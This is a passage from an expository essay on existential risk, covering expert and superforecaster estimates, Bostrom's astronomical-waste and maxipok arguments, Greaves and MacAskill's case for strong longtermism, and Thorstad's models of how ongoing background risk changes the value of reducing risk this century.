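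The AI experts in the 2022 tournament gave a 12% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100, without assuming rapid progress. Expert opinion has not obviously become more pessimistic since then, even though AI improved faster than forecasters expected. However, the two panels had different members and answered different questions. The new survey did not ask about extinction. In 2022 the AI experts thought extinction was a quarter as likely as catastrophe, and the superforecasters thought it was less than a fifth as likely. If similar ratios held now, a 10% chance of catastrophe would correspond to an extinction risk of about 2%. This is a rough guess, and it leaves out disasters that permanently ruin the future without killing many people.

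In a survey announced by the University of Queensland (2026), experts judged that 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk each had more than a 10% chance of catastrophic results within five years if nobody acted to reduce them. "Catastrophic" could mean a million deaths, losses of over $100 billion, or the global collapse of democracy and civil rights, so many events could qualify without threatening humanity's future.

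The result is hard to reconcile with the other panel, whose median expert gave at most a one-in-four chance that AI would cause at least one event with 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2031. Eighteen separate risks of over 10% should give a much higher combined chance, unless nearly all of them happened together. The assumption that nobody acts may explain some of the difference, since the Queensland experts put only five of the 24 risks above 10% with practical measures in place.

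### When a calculation may be wrong

Very low estimates have a problem of their own. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a calculated probability is really the probability of disaster *if the calculation is sound*. The theory behind it may be false, the model may leave something out, or somebody may have made a slip in the arithmetic. The full probability is

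P(disaster) = P(disaster if sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster if flawed) × P(flawed).

Their test case was the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, which some people feared might create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that a physicist at an Oxford conference put the probability below 10^−40. Suppose the argument behind that figure has a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing a serious flaw, and that if it does, the chance of disaster is one in a million. The probability that the argument is flawed and disaster follows is then 10^−3 × 10^−6 = 10^−9. The total probability of disaster is also about 10^−9, since 10^−40 is negligible by comparison, and more precise physics within the same argument wouldn't change it.

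A second argument that relies on different assumptions would help a great deal. If each argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and the flaws are independent, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million and the risk falls to 10^−12. But the chance of disaster *given* a flaw is still a matter of judgement, and a flawed argument for safety is not evidence of danger.

The same reasoning weakens the strictest ceiling on natural extinction risk. Under the model used by Snyder-Beattie and colleagues, humanity's survival so far would be a one-in-a-million event if the risk were 1 in 14,000 a year. But the chance that the model is wrong is surely greater than one in a million. This makes the evidence from fossils and craters more valuable, because any errors in it would have different causes. The same reasoning also counts against the superforecasters' median of 0.0001%, or one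 in a million, for extinction from AI by 2030, because few arguments about a new technology deserve that much confidence.

### Whether the estimates mean anything

Critics think the higher estimates depend heavily on who is asked and how the questions are worded. In a survey of AI researchers by the organisation AI Impacts, half the respondents gave at least a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly permanent. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich declined to take part after reading the questions, because he thought many were written from the viewpoint of people who already feared disaster. The tournament's sample of experts was also skewed. About 42% of them, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, where existential risk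 is a common concern.

The wording of a question can affect estimates even more. In a public survey by the tournament's organisers, people who answered in odds, such as "1 in 10,000", gave estimates of extinction risk about a million times lower than people who answered in percentages. Percentages may draw people towards numbers between 1 and 99, while odds may remind them of lotteries. An employee of the institute expected a smaller effect among experts and superforecasters, who are more used to the subject or to probabilities, but the tournament had not tested this. People who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high ones for pandemics and nuclear war, so some of the disagreement may reflect general outlook more than knowledge of particular dangers.

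There is also a more direct argument for low estimates. *Extinction of the human species*, a 2025 review, notes that to cause extinction, a catastrophe would have to kill virtually everyone, across all the environments people live in, and leave any survivors unable to sustain themselves or reproduce. Sceptics in the tournament argued that an AI would gain little by hunting down millions of people in remote places. Others replied that it might instead use up resources those people needed, or make the planet uninhabitable. The sceptics' argument is a good reason to consider extinction much less likely than catastrophe, as both groups did. It is a weaker reason to doubt a permanent loss of control, which people in remote places could survive.

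Not all of the biases raise the estimates. Superforecasters are a fairly small social group and often discuss forecasts with one another. Hadshar notes that this may explain why they scored better at predicting other people's answers, an advantage that came from predicting each other's.

*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) defends the use of such estimates by comparison with the *Challenger* space shuttle, which launched in 1986 despite engineers' warnings and broke apart, killing its crew. Those engineers had no large statistical trials either. People who manage risks often have to work with imprecise and disputed expert judgements, and when doing nothing is one of the options, they still have to choose even if they refuse to name a probability. This argument is right up to a point, but the engineers knew their machine and had seen parts of it fail, whereas nobody has seen a human extinction. Someone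 who must choose but can't decide between the superforecasters' 1% and Ord's one in six would do better to work through the decision with each figure than to rely on their average.

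## The expected-value argument for putting existential risk first

In the expected-value argument, the value of reducing existential risk is the value an existential catastrophe would destroy multiplied by how much people could lower its probability. A project that lowers the chance of extinction by one percentage point is therefore worth the same whether the initial chance was 17% or 2%, though a reduction of that size is probably easier when the risk is higher.

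### Speed and safety

In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) started with what is lost by delaying space settlement. The stars are already burning, and a civilisation that settled them could use their energy to support happy lives, so each year of delay wastes some of that energy. He considered only the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that contains the Milky Way, and assumed it had 10^13 stars.

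If computers around each star ran 10^25 human minds, the supercluster would hold 10^38 people at once. With lives of 100 years, each century of delay would mean 10^38 fewer lives. A century has about 3 × 10^9 seconds, so each second of delay would mean about 3 × 10^28 fewer lives, which Bostrom rounds up to 10^29. If ten billion biological humans lived around each star instead, each second of delay would still mean about 30 trillion fewer lives.

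This looks like an argument for developing technology as fast as possible. Bostrom drew a different conclusion, because a delay loses only a small part of the settled period, while an existential catastrophe loses all of it. To compare the two, suppose that a settled civilisation would produce value v each year, that it would last T years if it began now, and that it begins d years late with probability p. Its expected value is

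p × v × (T − d).

Adding 0.01 to p gains about 0.01 × v × T, and a delay of d years loses p × v × d. The gain and loss are equal when d = 0.01T/p. If T is a billion years, d is at least 10 million years, since p can't be more than 1. If p is 0.5, d is 20 million years. This agrees with Bostrom's claim that one percentage point less existential risk is worth a delay of over 10 million years.

The result doesn't depend much on why delay is harmful. If the only harm were the loss Ord estimates, one part in five billion of the reachable galaxies each year, reducing existential risk by one percentage point would justify a delay of about 50 million years.

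Bostrom goes too far, though, when he adds that even the slightest effect on the probability of settlement outweighs any effect on its timing. If settlement is likely and would last a billion years, starting ten years sooner is worth about as much as lowering the risk by 10^-8. Someone who could bring settlement forward by a decade, and whose best safety project would lower the risk by less than 10^-8, should work on earlier settlement. Humanity can probably lower the risk by much more than that, so his conclusion is sound advice for a civilisation. An individual with a tiny influence over both would have to compare the two effects.

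Bostrom's argument assumes the total view and that the future lives would be worth living. Someone who values friendship, character or art as well as happiness could reach the same conclusion, provided that more of these things is better. The online reference entry *Astronomical waste* points out that later writers often use "astronomical waste" for the loss if humanity never expands at all. Bostrom used the term for a different loss, although his argument treats the loss from never expanding as more important.

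People who care only about those who exist now, or will exist anyway, would not count most of these lives. For them, extinction in 2003 would have taken an average of perhaps 40 years from each of six billion people. Bostrom considers that a disaster on roughly the scale of world poverty or disease, so preventing it would be very important but would not outweigh everything else. But he also thinks it unreasonable to give less than about a 1% chance that some people now alive will live to enjoy the settlement of space. If billions of years of excellent life would be good enough for them, even a 1% chance of it has enormous expected value. These people would have to survive until the technology arrived, so someone with this view has to weigh the risk of a catastrophe against the risk of their dying of old age first. On the total view, Bostrom says, reducing the risk of catastrophe should always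 take priority.

### A millionth of a percentage point

Bostrom's 2013 paper has a simpler calculation, which leaves out space and computers. It uses his estimate of 10^16 future lives on Earth. One millionth of one percentage point is 10^-6 × 10^-2 = 10^-8, and

10^-8 × 10^16 = 10^8.

Reducing existential risk by 10^-8, a change too small for anyone to measure, is therefore worth 100 million lives in expectation by Bostrom's calculation. This assumes an absolute reduction, which subtracts 10^-8 from the probability itself. If the risk were 1%, a relative reduction of 10^-8 would lower the probability by only 10^-10 and save an expected one million lives.

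Bostrom repeats the calculation for the 10^52 lives that minds running on computers might have. He gives this total only a 1% chance of being right, which leaves 10^50 expected lives. Cutting the risk by one billionth of one billionth of a percentage point, or 10^-20, would then be worth 10^30 lives. Bostrom instead gives the value as a hundred billion times a billion lives, or 10^20, which understates his own case by a factor of ten billion. The exact numbers matter little to the argument when they are this large.

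The calculation applies to ordinary good works too. The direct benefit of saving a billion lives equals that of lowering existential risk by one in ten million when 10^16 lives are at stake. Saving a billion people would very likely change existential risk by more than that, through its effects on politics, economies and research. Bostrom concludes that this indirect effect is almost certainly larger than the direct benefit, but he doesn't say whether it would be good or bad. If nobody can tell, the argument provides no clear guidance on whether to save the billion.

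Both versions treat avoiding a catastrophe as if it secured the whole estimated future. Thorstad objects that people today can reduce the danger in their own century but have little control over later centuries.

### Maxipok

In 2003 Bostrom told utilitarians to make reducing existential risk their first, second, third and fourth priorities. By 2013 he had expressed this advice as the maxipok rule, which is to maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe.

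Bostrom limits the rule to people acting out of impersonal concern for humankind as a whole, so it doesn't cover how parents should treat their children. He calls it at best a rule of thumb, because there are moral ends besides preventing existential catastrophe. It is meant to help people set priorities, since unrestricted altruism is too scarce to use on projects that do much less good.

Maxipok also ignores differences in value between OK outcomes, which affect expected value. Suppose one policy raises the chance of an OK outcome from 80% to 81%, while another leaves it at 80% but makes every OK outcome 5% better. If an ordinary OK outcome is worth 100 and a catastrophe is worth nothing, the first policy has an expected value of 81 and the second has 84, but under maxipok the first is better. Maxipok is a good substitute for expected value only when people can change the probability of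 catastrophe much more easily than the quality of the future if catastrophe is avoided.

People sometimes confuse maxipok with maximin, the principle of choosing the action whose worst possible result is least bad, but the two can recommend opposite actions. Suppose a society can spend money either on refuges that halve its chance of extinction or on a feast. Extinction remains possible either way, because nobody can eliminate some dangers. Bostrom's example is a change in the physical state of empty space, which might have begun in a distant galaxy a billion years ago and could arrive at any moment. The worst result of either choice is therefore extinction, but the feast at least gives people some enjoyment first. Maximin recommends the feast because only the worst case counts, however unlikely it is, while maxipok recommends the refuges because they make extinction less likely.

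### The case for strong longtermism

In *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill try to show that the conclusion holds under much more cautious assumptions than Bostrom's. They circulated the paper in 2019, revised it in 2021, and later published it as a chapter in *Essays on Longtermism*, edited by Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad (2025). The 2019 version used a single estimate of 10^15 future people, while the 2021 version, which contains the calculations below, uses three estimates.

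Their axiological thesis is that far-future effects decide which options are best. They derive it from the claim that the best benefits a society can buy for the far future, without doing net harm in the near future, are many times larger than the best benefits it can buy for the near future.

A small example shows why the thesis follows. Suppose the best option for the near future produces 1 unit of value there, and the best harmless option for the far future produces 10 units there. The best option overall must then be worth at least 10. Any option at least 90% as good must be worth at least 9, and at most 1 of that can come from the near future. So at least 8 must come from the far future, which is most of what anyone could achieve there and eight times the largest near-term benefit. If the ratio were a million instead of ten, near-term effects would hardly affect the ranking.

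One objection is that the effects of an action fade, so nobody can expect to make much difference more than a century from now. Greaves and MacAskill accept this for many decisions, but reply that some conditions of the world, which they call persistent states, would last for an extremely long time once they began. Extinction is the clearest example, since humanity is very unlikely to evolve again. If the world may soon enter one of two persistent states, one much better than the other, and people can change the odds of which it enters, then the expected effects of their action won't fade quickly. The argument works only if survival is also persistent, which is less certain.

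For the near future they use insecticide-treated bednets, which save a life from malaria for about $4,000, or 0.025 lives per $100. They chose this as a rough upper limit, and they admit that more speculative projects might do better. For the far future they multiply the reduction in extinction risk by the expected number of future people:

- The main estimate is 10^24, which they consider a low figure, since a 0.01% chance of biological humans filling the Milky Way would add 10^32 by itself.
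- The low estimate is 10^18. A one-in-a-billion chance that biological humans fill the Solar System would be enough to produce it.
- The restricted estimate is 10^14, their figure for people who stay on Earth, with no chance of space settlement or digital minds.

### What an asteroid survey cost per life

Greaves and MacAskill's most concrete example is the Spaceguard Survey, which NASA began in 1996 to find asteroids that might hit Earth. By 2012 it had cost $71 million and tracked asteroids at least ten kilometres wide across more than 99% of the sky. Thorstad reports that Greaves and MacAskill estimate the cost at fourteen cents per life saved.

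Their inputs make it possible to check this. They put the remaining chance of a ten-kilometre asteroid hitting the Earth in the next hundred years at 1 in 150 million. If the survey had removed 99% of the danger, the chance beforehand was about 1 in 1.5 million. They assume that such an impact would have a 1% chance of causing extinction, and that warning, by giving people time to deflect the asteroid or store food, would cut that chance by a twentieth. The survey therefore lowered extinction risk by about

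(1/1,500,000) × 0.99 × 0.01 × 0.05 = 3.3 × 10^-10,

or one in three billion. Dividing this among 710,000 lots of $100 gives 4.6 × 10^-16 per $100, which agrees with the rounded 5 × 10^-16 that Greaves and MacAskill report.

On the low estimate of 10^18 future people, the survey saved about 330 million expected lives at 21 cents each. With 10^14 people it saved about 33,000 at roughly $2,100 each, and on the main estimate of 10^24 each life cost a minute fraction of a cent. The fourteen-cent figure matches none of these. It probably came from dividing the survey's $71 million cost by the 500 million lives that Greaves and MacAskill mention, but that is the number saved by *each $100* on the main estimate. Fourteen cents happens to be close to the correct 21 cents for the low estimate.

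Thorstad, in *The scope of longtermism*, gives another estimate of about $7 per life. He considers asteroids over one kilometre wide, which hit the Earth about once in 6,000 centuries, and supposes that an undetected one would have a one-in-a-million chance of causing extinction. He uses a cost of $70 million and a future of 10^13 lives. Multiplying these as he describes gives 10^13 × (1/6,000) × 10^-6, or about 1,700 lives, at $42,000 each. The result is $7 only if the 1 in 6,000 is left out. The corrected cost is about ten times that of saving a life with bednets, even if warning were certain to prevent extinction. With 10^18 future lives, however, the same calculation gives 42 cents per life.

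Whether the survey was extremely good or poor value for money depends mostly on the size of the future. Thorstad grants, for the sake of argument, that its far-future benefits outweighed all near-term ones, but he considers such cases unusual.

Further spending also reduces risk by much less per dollar than earlier spending did. Finding almost all the remaining large asteroids would cost up to $1.2 billion, and only a hundredth as much risk is left to remove. Greaves and MacAskill compare this spending with two other ways to spend money, using the same three population estimates.

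| Expected lives saved per $100 | Main (10^24) | Low (10^18) | Restricted (10^14) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spaceguard Survey to 2012 | 500 million | 500 | 0.05 |
| Finding the remaining large asteroids | 300,000 | 0.3 | 0.00003 |
| Stronger health systems against pandemics | 200 million | 200 | 0.02 |
| Reducing risks from advanced AI | 1 trillion | 1 million | 100 |
| Bednets, near-term benefits only | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 |

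The pandemic figures are based on an assumed 1 in 22,000 chance of extinction from a pandemic this century, and on the assumption that spending $250 billion would reduce that chance by 1%. For AI, Greaves and MacAskill assume at least a 0.1% chance of a catastrophe as bad as extinction, and suppose that $1 billion of well-chosen spending would prevent 1% of such catastrophes. They say that no hard quantitative evidence supports a figure for AI.

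On the main and low estimates, every project in the table does more good than bednets. On the restricted estimate, the remaining asteroid work does about 1/800 as much good as bednets, and the pandemic work does slightly less good than bednets. Of the projects a donor can still fund, only the AI work does more. Someone who rules out space settlement and digital minds therefore has to base the case for existential risk on the AI figure, which is the least measured in the table. That figure could be 1,000 times too high and the spending would still do four times as much good as bednets, but this margin doesn't help if the work fails to reduce the risk at all.

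Greaves and MacAskill add that even if people doubt all these projects, a society could pay for research into which ones work, or invest its money until a good opportunity appears. A critic who rejects their conclusion because nothing can be done would have to be nearly certain that no useful project exists, that none will appear later and that research wouldn't find one. This is a strong reply to someone who says only that the numbers are uncertain, but a weaker one to someone who thinks that better research would show the benefits to be small, or that later governments would ignore the results or misuse the invested money.

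### The premises

Critics can accept much of this reasoning and still reject the conclusion. *Is extinction risk mitigation uniquely cost effective* summarises work by Alexandrie and Eden, who grant that good lives add value whenever they occur and that most of them lie in the far future, but deny that preventing extinction is a uniquely cost-effective way to increase their number. Thorstad draws on their work to suggest that a war or famine in the coming decades might change the number of future lives by a tenth or a hundredth as much as extinction would. Preventing such a disaster could then be the better use of money, provided it were sufficiently cheaper or more likely to work.

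The full argument needs six premises:

1. Survival now leads to a long future. If it doesn't, preventing a catastrophe today saves only the time until the next one.
2. No other lasting change that people could make is comparable. If one is, the far future may still matter most, but existential risk need not come first.
3. Future lives add value. If they don't, extinction is bad mainly for the people it kills and for what they care about.
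4. Later benefits count fully. If their value shrinks by 1% a year, about 63% of the value of an endless, unchanging future falls within the next century.
5. Expected value holds even at tiny probabilities. If it doesn't, a 10^-8 chance of saving 10^16 lives may be worth less than saving one person for certain.
6. People can foresee the effects of their actions well enough. If they can't, nobody knows whether a project makes a catastrophe less likely or more so.

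## What reducing risk this century is worth if later centuries are dangerous too

If later centuries are about as dangerous as this one, a project that prevents a catastrophe is worth much less than Bostrom's calculation implies, because humanity will probably lose most of the future that follows anyway. His calculation counts that entire future as the project's benefit.

In *High risk, low reward*, David Thorstad calculates how much less reducing risk this century is worth if later centuries are dangerous too. He changes the assumptions of a model from Ord one at a time. He accepts the total view and expected value throughout, so his disagreement with Bostrom and Ord is about how risk will change over time. In most versions of the model, reducing risk is worth less when the risk is higher, which is awkward for people who think existential risk is high.

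### The simple model

The model assumes that every century humanity survives has the same value, v, and that every century has the same risk of catastrophe, r. It also assumes that every existential catastrophe is an extinction, so nothing of value comes afterwards. A century counts only if humanity reaches the end of it. The chance of reaching the end of the second century is (1 − r)², of the third (1 − r)³, and so on, so the expected value of the future is

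v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r.

At a risk of 20% per century, the future is worth only four centuries. At 0.1%, it is worth 999.

Now suppose a project cuts this century's risk by a fraction f, from r to (1 − f)r, and does nothing about later risks. The chance of surviving this century rises by fr. If humanity does survive it, it gets this century's value, v, plus a future that is again worth v(1 − r)/r, which makes v/r in total. The project is therefore worth

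fr × v/r = fv.

The project's value does not depend on the risk r. Halving this century's risk from 20% to 10% is worth half a century, and so is halving it from 2% to 1%. When the risk is higher, the project removes more danger, but the future it protects is shorter in the same proportion. Even a project that removed all of this century's risk would be worth only one extra century.

The value of reducing this century's risk depends on the size of the reduction. Thorstad gives the example of a project that lowers the risk by a trillionth of itself. If a century holds ten billion lives, the project saves an expected hundredth of a life, and lifting several people out of poverty may well be better. But if $250 billion could lower the total risk by 1%, the same formula would value that at 100 million lives. That is $2,500 per life, less than the $4,000 Greaves and MacAskill give for saving a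 life with bednets. Nobody knows whether $250 billion would achieve this. Still, on the simple model, reducing existential risk could be a good cause, though it would have to compete with others on cost.

### Absolute cuts, growth and lasting reductions

Halving a 20% risk is probably harder than halving a 2% risk, which may be a reason to measure absolute reductions instead of relative ones. If f is an absolute reduction, the project is worth fv/r, so cutting the risk by one percentage point is worth 0.05v when the risk is 20% and 0.5v when it is 2%. This change therefore further weakens the case for the project for people who believe the risk is high.

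The reason is that r has two jobs in the model, as the risk in this century and as the risk in every later one. If this century's risk is r₁ and the later risk is r₂, a relative cut of f is worth

f × r₁ × v/r₂.

Reducing existential risk this century is worth more if the risk is high now, but less if it will be high in later centuries. Thorstad observes that people who argue against prioritising existential risk by saying that the risk is low may have been helping their opponents. He is right about those who think the risk is low in every century. But someone who thinks only that the present risk is exaggerated, and expects later centuries to be dangerous, has a good objection.

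Assuming that every century is equally valuable looks too pessimistic, since later centuries may have more people living longer and better lives. *High risk, low reward* models three kinds of growth, in which the value of the Nth century is N, N² or N³ times v. Cubic growth could occur if settlers spread through space in all directions at a steady speed, because the volume they occupied would grow with the cube of time. The table shows the value of a 10% relative reduction in this century's risk.

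| Growth in value | Risk of 20% per century | 2% | 0.2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1v | 0.1v | 0.1v |
| Linear | 0.5v | 5v | 50v |
| Quadratic | 4.5v | 495v | 49,950v |
| Cubic | 60.5v | 73,505v | 75 million v |

If the value of each century grows over time, reducing risk this century is worth much more, but mostly if the risk per century is low. With quadratic growth, someone who puts that risk at 20% should value the reduction about 10,000 times less than someone who puts it at 0.2%. Thorstad doubts that cubic growth is realistic, because world population will probably shrink and because space settlers would have to start soon and keep expanding for many centuries.

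He rejects endless exponential growth. With a 20% risk each century, growth of only 25% per century, or about 0.22% a year, would make the expected value of the future infinite. Economies now grow much faster than that, but they can't do so forever. If income per person rose by 2.1% a year from today's $12,000, it would exceed $10^100 within 110 centuries.

None of these growth models includes a large jump in value that comes early. Bentham's Bulldog (2025), in *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, argues that even a civilisation certain to destroy itself within 10,000 years might first create enormous value, for example by running large numbers of happy digital minds. This objection is stronger than it may sound. Greaves and MacAskill suppose that the Solar System could hold 10^19 people, a billion times as many as their figure for the Earth. If humanity got there after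 20 centuries, with a 20% risk in every century before and after, then cutting this century's risk by a tenth would be worth

0.1 × 10^9 × 0.8^20 × v,

or about 1.2 million v. If it took 100 centuries, the same cut would be worth only about 0.12v, hardly more than the 0.1v it would be worth if nobody ever left the Earth. A constant high risk limits how long the future lasts, but it doesn't limit how much a single century can contain, so the question becomes how soon a very large civilisation could exist.

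Thorstad also considers projects that lower risk in later centuries. A project that removed all risk for the next N centuries, after which it returned to its old level, would be worth Nv. If a project cut the risk by a fraction f in every century forever, its value would be

f/(1 − f) × v/r.

At a 20% risk per century, a permanent cut of a tenth is worth five-ninths of a century, and a permanent cut of nine-tenths is worth 45 centuries. The value grows without limit as the cut approaches 100%, and a permanent cut of 99.99% would be worth about 50,000 centuries. So a project could still have astronomical value if it made humanity almost completely and permanently safe. Thorstad knows of no proposal that could eliminate risk permanently. An institution founded for this purpose would have to last, or keep producing successors, for millions of years.

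### A billion years at one in a million

Bostrom's figure of 100 million lives for lowering existential risk by 10^-8 assumes that humanity could last a billion years, or ten million centuries. Thorstad points out that the sum works only if the 10^-8 comes off the cumulative risk over all ten million. The chance of surviving that long is (1 − r)^10,000,000, and for it to reach even 10^-8, the risk must be no higher than about 1.8 × 10^-6 per century. (Thorstad's working paper gives 1.6 × 10^-6, which is slightly too low.)

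If existential risk is 20% per century, humanity's chance of lasting a billion years is effectively zero. Raising that chance to 10^-8 would require cutting the risk in every century by a factor of about 100,000. On these assumptions, people alive today could not come close to achieving this increase, which Bostrom presents as very small.

It would also require cooperation between generations that never meet. Suppose humanity wants an average risk of one in a million per century, and the present generation runs a risk of one in ten. About 100,000 later generations would have to run no risk to bring the average down to that target. Each would bear most of the burden of its own caution and get only a tiny part of the benefit, and no generation can punish its descendants for breaking the agreement.

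But Bostrom never said the risk would stay at 20%. If humanity would have a 10% chance of lasting the full billion years after surviving this century, then lowering this century's risk by 10^-8 adds 10^-9 to its chance of lasting that long. By his figures, that is still worth ten million lives, a tenth of his original total. Thorstad's objection is therefore very serious if high risk is permanent, but quite minor if there is a fair chance that risk will fall.

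### The cost of biosecurity

Removing one danger also leaves the others in place. Thorstad's second "mistake" is to ignore this background risk, and his example is an estimate that Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie published in 2017. They asked what it would cost per year of life to spend $250 billion on protection against biological catastrophes such as bioterrorism and laboratory leaks. They supposed that the money would lower the number of such catastrophes by 1%. They also assumed that without a catastrophe there would be ten billion people for the next million years, or 10^16 years of life. If N is the expected number of biological catastrophes per century without the programme, the cost per year of life is

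$250 billion/(N × 10^16 × 0.01).

Three ways of estimating N gave very different answers. With the highest value, 0.02, saving a year of life costs about 13 cents.

This calculation treats everyone who escapes a biological catastrophe as safe for the rest of the million years. Thorstad keeps the other assumptions and adds a total risk of r per century, of which b is biological. Ten billion people live 10^12 years in total over a century. If the programme lowers b by 1% in every century, it adds about 10^12 × 0.01b/r² years of life. If it lowers b only in this century, which Thorstad thinks more realistic, it adds 10^12 × 0.01b/r.

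| Biological catastrophes per century | Original cost per year of life | Lower risk in every century, r = 20% | Lower risk in this century only, r = 20% | Lower risk in this century only, r = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 to 0.02 | $0.13 to $0.50 | $50 to $200 | $250 to $1,000 | $25 to $50 |
| 0.0000016 to 0.00008 | $31 to $1,600 | $12,500 to $625,000 | $62,500 to $3.1 million | $3,100 to $156,000 |
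| 0.00005 to 0.00014 | $18 to $50 | $7,100 to $20,000 | $36,000 to $100,000 | $1,800 to $5,000 |

The table follows Thorstad's formulas. Thorstad's working paper has different figures in two places, $5.00 where the formula gives $0.50 and $13 where it gives $25. In the last column, the first row stops at a biological risk of 1%, since b can't be larger than r.

Thorstad compares these figures with a benchmark of about $100 per year of life, based on the best global health charities. Every original range falls at least partly below $100, but once the benefit is limited to this century, only the top row of the last column does. Governments often pay tens of thousands of dollars for a year of life, so some of the other figures would still look reasonable by that standard.

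Background risk matters much less if it is low. When r is 1% and the programme works in every century, the costs are almost the same as in the original estimate. This is partly a coincidence, because 1/r² is then 10,000, which is also the number of centuries in a million years. The choice of N also makes a large difference at any level of background risk. The highest and lowest estimates differ by a factor of 12,500, while Thorstad's corrections at a 20% risk multiply the cost by at most 2,000.

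Millett and Snyder-Beattie estimated the danger and the size of the future separately and then multiplied them, but a more dangerous world has a smaller expected future. Whatever the figures, an estimate of a project's value has to use consistent assumptions about both.

### A time of perils

People who think existential risk is high now can still expect a long future if the danger is temporary. The astronomer Carl Sagan imagined that many civilisations invent technologies powerful enough to destroy them, and that some learn to control these technologies while others die. He called this the time of perils. Thorstad uses "the time of perils hypothesis" for the claim that existential risk will stay high for a few centuries and then fall to a low level if humanity survives.

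To model it, *High risk, low reward* supposes that the risk is r for the first N centuries and a much lower r_l in every century after that. The safe period is worth V_SAFE = v(1 − r_l)/r_l to a civilisation that has just reached it. Cutting this century's risk by a fraction f is then worth

fv[1 − (1 − r)^N] + r(1 − r)^(N−1) f V_SAFE.

The first part is the benefit during the dangerous period, which can never exceed v. The second part could make the project extremely valuable. It is the rise in this century's chance of survival, rf, multiplied by the chance of surviving the other dangerous centuries, (1 − r)^(N−1), and by the value of the safe future.

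The next table gives the value of cutting this century's risk by a tenth when each dangerous century has a 20% risk. The first three rows are Thorstad's, and the last applies his formula to a later risk of one in a million.

| Later risk per century | 2 dangerous centuries | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6v | 0.9v | 0.4v | 0.1v | 0.1v |
| 0.1% | 16v | 8.3v | 2.8v | 0.4v | 0.1v |
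| 0.01% | 160v | 82v | 26.9v | 3v | 0.1v |
| 0.0001% | 16,000v | 8,200v | 2,700v | 290v | 0.5v |

The running text of Thorstad's draft gives 160 centuries for two dangerous centuries followed by a risk of 0.1%. The correct figure is 16 centuries, and 160 is the figure for a later risk of 0.01%.

Reducing risk this century is worth a great deal only if the dangerous period is short and later risk is very low. Thorstad compares a person who has a 20% chance of dying on each day of a weekend with one who has the same chance on every day of a year. The first has a 64% chance of surviving and should try hard to improve it, while the second has almost no chance and would do better to enjoy the time left.

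If the time of perils is short, a higher present risk can make reducing it more valuable. The factor r(1 − r)^(N−1) increases with r until r reaches 1/N. The value of a given relative cut in risk therefore peaks at a risk of 50% per century if the danger will last two centuries, 20% if it will last five, and 2% if it will last fifty. Ord's estimate of one in six is below the peak for a danger lasting two or three centuries, so it doesn't weaken the case for reducing risk for someone who expects the danger to end that soon.

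### Reasons to expect the risk to fall

The usual explanation for a high present risk is that people have invented very destructive technologies. But later generations will presumably invent more. Anyone who expects the risk to fall has to explain why safety will improve faster than the means of destruction.

Sagan's answer was that humanity needed to become wiser. He thought its power had outgrown its wisdom, and Ord agrees. Ord treats humanity as a single agent still in its infancy, which might acquire virtues such as patience, prudence and unity even if individual people change little. Bostrom has written that an optimist could expect people to reason better and think more about global risks over this century.

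Thorstad finds this too vague to support a fall in risk from 20% to 0.1% or less, a factor of at least 200. He tries to make it more precise by considering two of the virtues. A world government would answer to twenty times as many people as a state that now answers to 5% of humanity, so it might take existential risk twenty times as seriously. Governments could become more patient if future generations had a voice in politics, for example through citizens' assemblies or special commissioners. But voters would probably reject a government much more patient than they are.

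The argument about unity is that a world government would care about more people, but it omits that such a government would also have no rival states to fight. This might nearly eliminate the risk from nuclear war, though it would do less to reduce the risk from small groups with engineered viruses. Wisdom could certainly make a large difference, but there is no good account of how it would permanently reduce risk by a factor of hundreds or thousands.

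#### Buying safety

A more exact argument comes from economics. As countries grow richer, their pollution often rises and then falls, a pattern called the environmental Kuznets curve. As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose, so they become willing to spend more on a clean environment. In a 2020 paper that he later developed with the economist Philip Trammell, Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that existential risk could follow the same path.

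By Thorstad's account, the 2020 model divides the economy into a part that makes consumer goods and a part that makes safety. Each part combines workers with its own technology. If C is the output of consumer goods and H the output of safety, the risk at any time is

δ × C^ε × H^(−β),

where δ, ε and β are constants. Consumption therefore raises the risk and safety lowers it. Aschenbrenner proves that a society which divides its resources in the best possible way will, under certain conditions, move enough workers and scientists into safety to drive the risk towards zero. The benefit of extra consumption must fall quickly as people get richer, and ε must not be much larger than β, so that safety can keep up with the danger. The risk may rise for several centuries before it falls.

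Humanity could have a real chance of surviving forever even if the time of perils ends gradually, as long as the risk keeps falling fast enough. If the risk started at 20% and halved every century, humanity would have about a 65% chance of never suffering a catastrophe. Even a much slower decline helps. If the risk were 20% divided by the number of the century (20% in the first, 10% in the second, 6.7% in the third and so on), the chance of lasting a billion years would be about 3%, compared with effectively zero at a constant 20%.

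Thorstad considers this one of the best arguments for the hypothesis, but he has several doubts. Most people who believe the risk is high are worried about AI and engineered pandemics, which come from new technology more than from consumption. If technology raises the risk directly, Aschenbrenner's proofs no longer apply as they stand, because both parts of the economy use technology. Safety research can also be dangerous. A method for deflecting asteroids away from the Earth could also be used to steer one towards it, and Ord, among others, thinks this makes deflection research a bad idea.

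The model also describes what a society would do if it chose well. Real countries have good reason to leave safety to others, since each pays the full cost of its own efforts and gets only part of the benefit. People who think existential risk is important usually complain that the world spends far too little on it, so they can hardly assume that it will soon spend the right amount. Richer societies may still become safer, but these objections show that the proof can't establish that they will.

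#### Settling other worlds

One disaster is less likely to kill everyone if people live on many planets. This is clearly true of asteroids and volcanoes. But Ord estimates the total natural risk over the next hundred years at one in ten thousand, and all existential risk at one in six, so removing natural risk would change the total very little. Thorstad doubts that a colony on Mars would protect much against a hostile AI powerful enough to take over the Earth, or against people determined to carry a deadly virus there. Some writers think space settlement would add to the danger by creating new military conflicts.

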